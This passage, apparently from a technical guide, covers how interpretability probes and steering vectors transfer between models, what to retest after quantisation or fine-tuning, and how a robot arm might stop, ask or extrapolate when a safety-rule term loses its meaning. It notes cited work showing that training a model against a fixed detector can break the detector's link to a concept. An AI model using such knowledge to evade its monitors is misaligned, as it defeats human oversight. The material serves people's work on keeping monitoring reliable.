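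$$r(x) = \big(\angle(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(h(x), h(a_k))\big)$$

Any model can produce this list. Probes trained on it kept an average of at least 85% of their above-chance performance when transferred between models in the groups used to develop the method. Outside those groups, the AUC for detecting unsafe replies ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. A transferred probe for correct mathematical reasoning scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though the model represented the concept well enough for a probe trained on that model to reach 0.79.

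Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead fitted linear maps between three models from different families. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though only three comparisons were clear by the researchers' preset criteria. A counterpart that still detects a concept in a new model may therefore no longer work for steering that model.

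### What to retest

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | A sample of the probes |
| Any fine-tuning, however small | Every probe and steering vector, starting with narrow concepts and those the training data concerns |
| Long further training or a new version | Every counterpart, as if the model were new |
| A new autoencoder, even for the same model | Every rule that names an entry |
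| A new workplace or group of users | Whether the term itself still means what the writer intended |

The test set should include the original held-out cases, the unusual ones (such as hands in gloves) and new kinds of case that have appeared since the last test. The engineer should measure missed cases and false alarms at the threshold in use, as well as AUC. If the specification says that the network uses a counterpart, the engineer should also repeat the swap experiments. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that training a model against a fixed detector can break the detector's link to the concept even when a new probe could still find the concept.

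Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. It ranked the probes better than simple averages did in three of four tests. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to check first, but not as a substitute for measuring the damage.

Developers can also try to keep a term's counterpart in the network from changing. Du and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty for changes in how far activations point along the refusal direction. A moderate penalty made the models safer without hurting their performance on the new task. A strong penalty made them safer still, but they learned less.

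### When a term no longer fits

Suppose the retest shows that "near" has no good counterpart for an arm that somebody is wearing. The arm can stop, ask or extrapolate.

Stopping needs no new interpretation of the term, and it suits an arm that is only cutting boxes. But stopping is dangerous if the arm is holding a heavy part above its wearer, so the specification has to define a safe way to stop using terms that are still valid. Frequent stops also give people a reason to switch the rule off.

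The system can ask someone who knows what the rule was for, which is the only real option for a term like "caloric" that turns out to refer to nothing. But asking takes time, and the system must first notice that the term no longer works. People also need to understand the question. If the new model describes the situation in terms nobody knows, a worker may approve a translation without realising what it permits.

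Extrapolating lets the arm keep working. De Blanc's average is one way to do it, but the average can hide a serious risk behind several harmless possibilities. A more cautious rule takes the worst score among the old states that might apply:

$$U_{\text{cautious}}(s) = \min_{i:\ \phi(i \mid s) > 0} U(i)$$

In the example, this lowers the score of "within reach" from 8 to 6. For "worn", where no old state can be ruled out, it gives 0. Even cautious extrapolation can't supply preferences that the old goal didn't contain. If the old model measured distance in whole metres and the new one uses centimetres, every distance between one and two metres gets the same score, so the goal doesn't favour 1.9 metres over 1.1. Fitting a smooth curve between the old scores would mean guessing what the writer wanted.

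The size of the mismatch is a reasonable basis for choosing. When the mismatch is small and a mistake would do little harm, the arm can extrapolate and record what it did. When the mismatch is as large as for "worn", the arm should stop the blade, keep supporting whatever it is holding, and ask.
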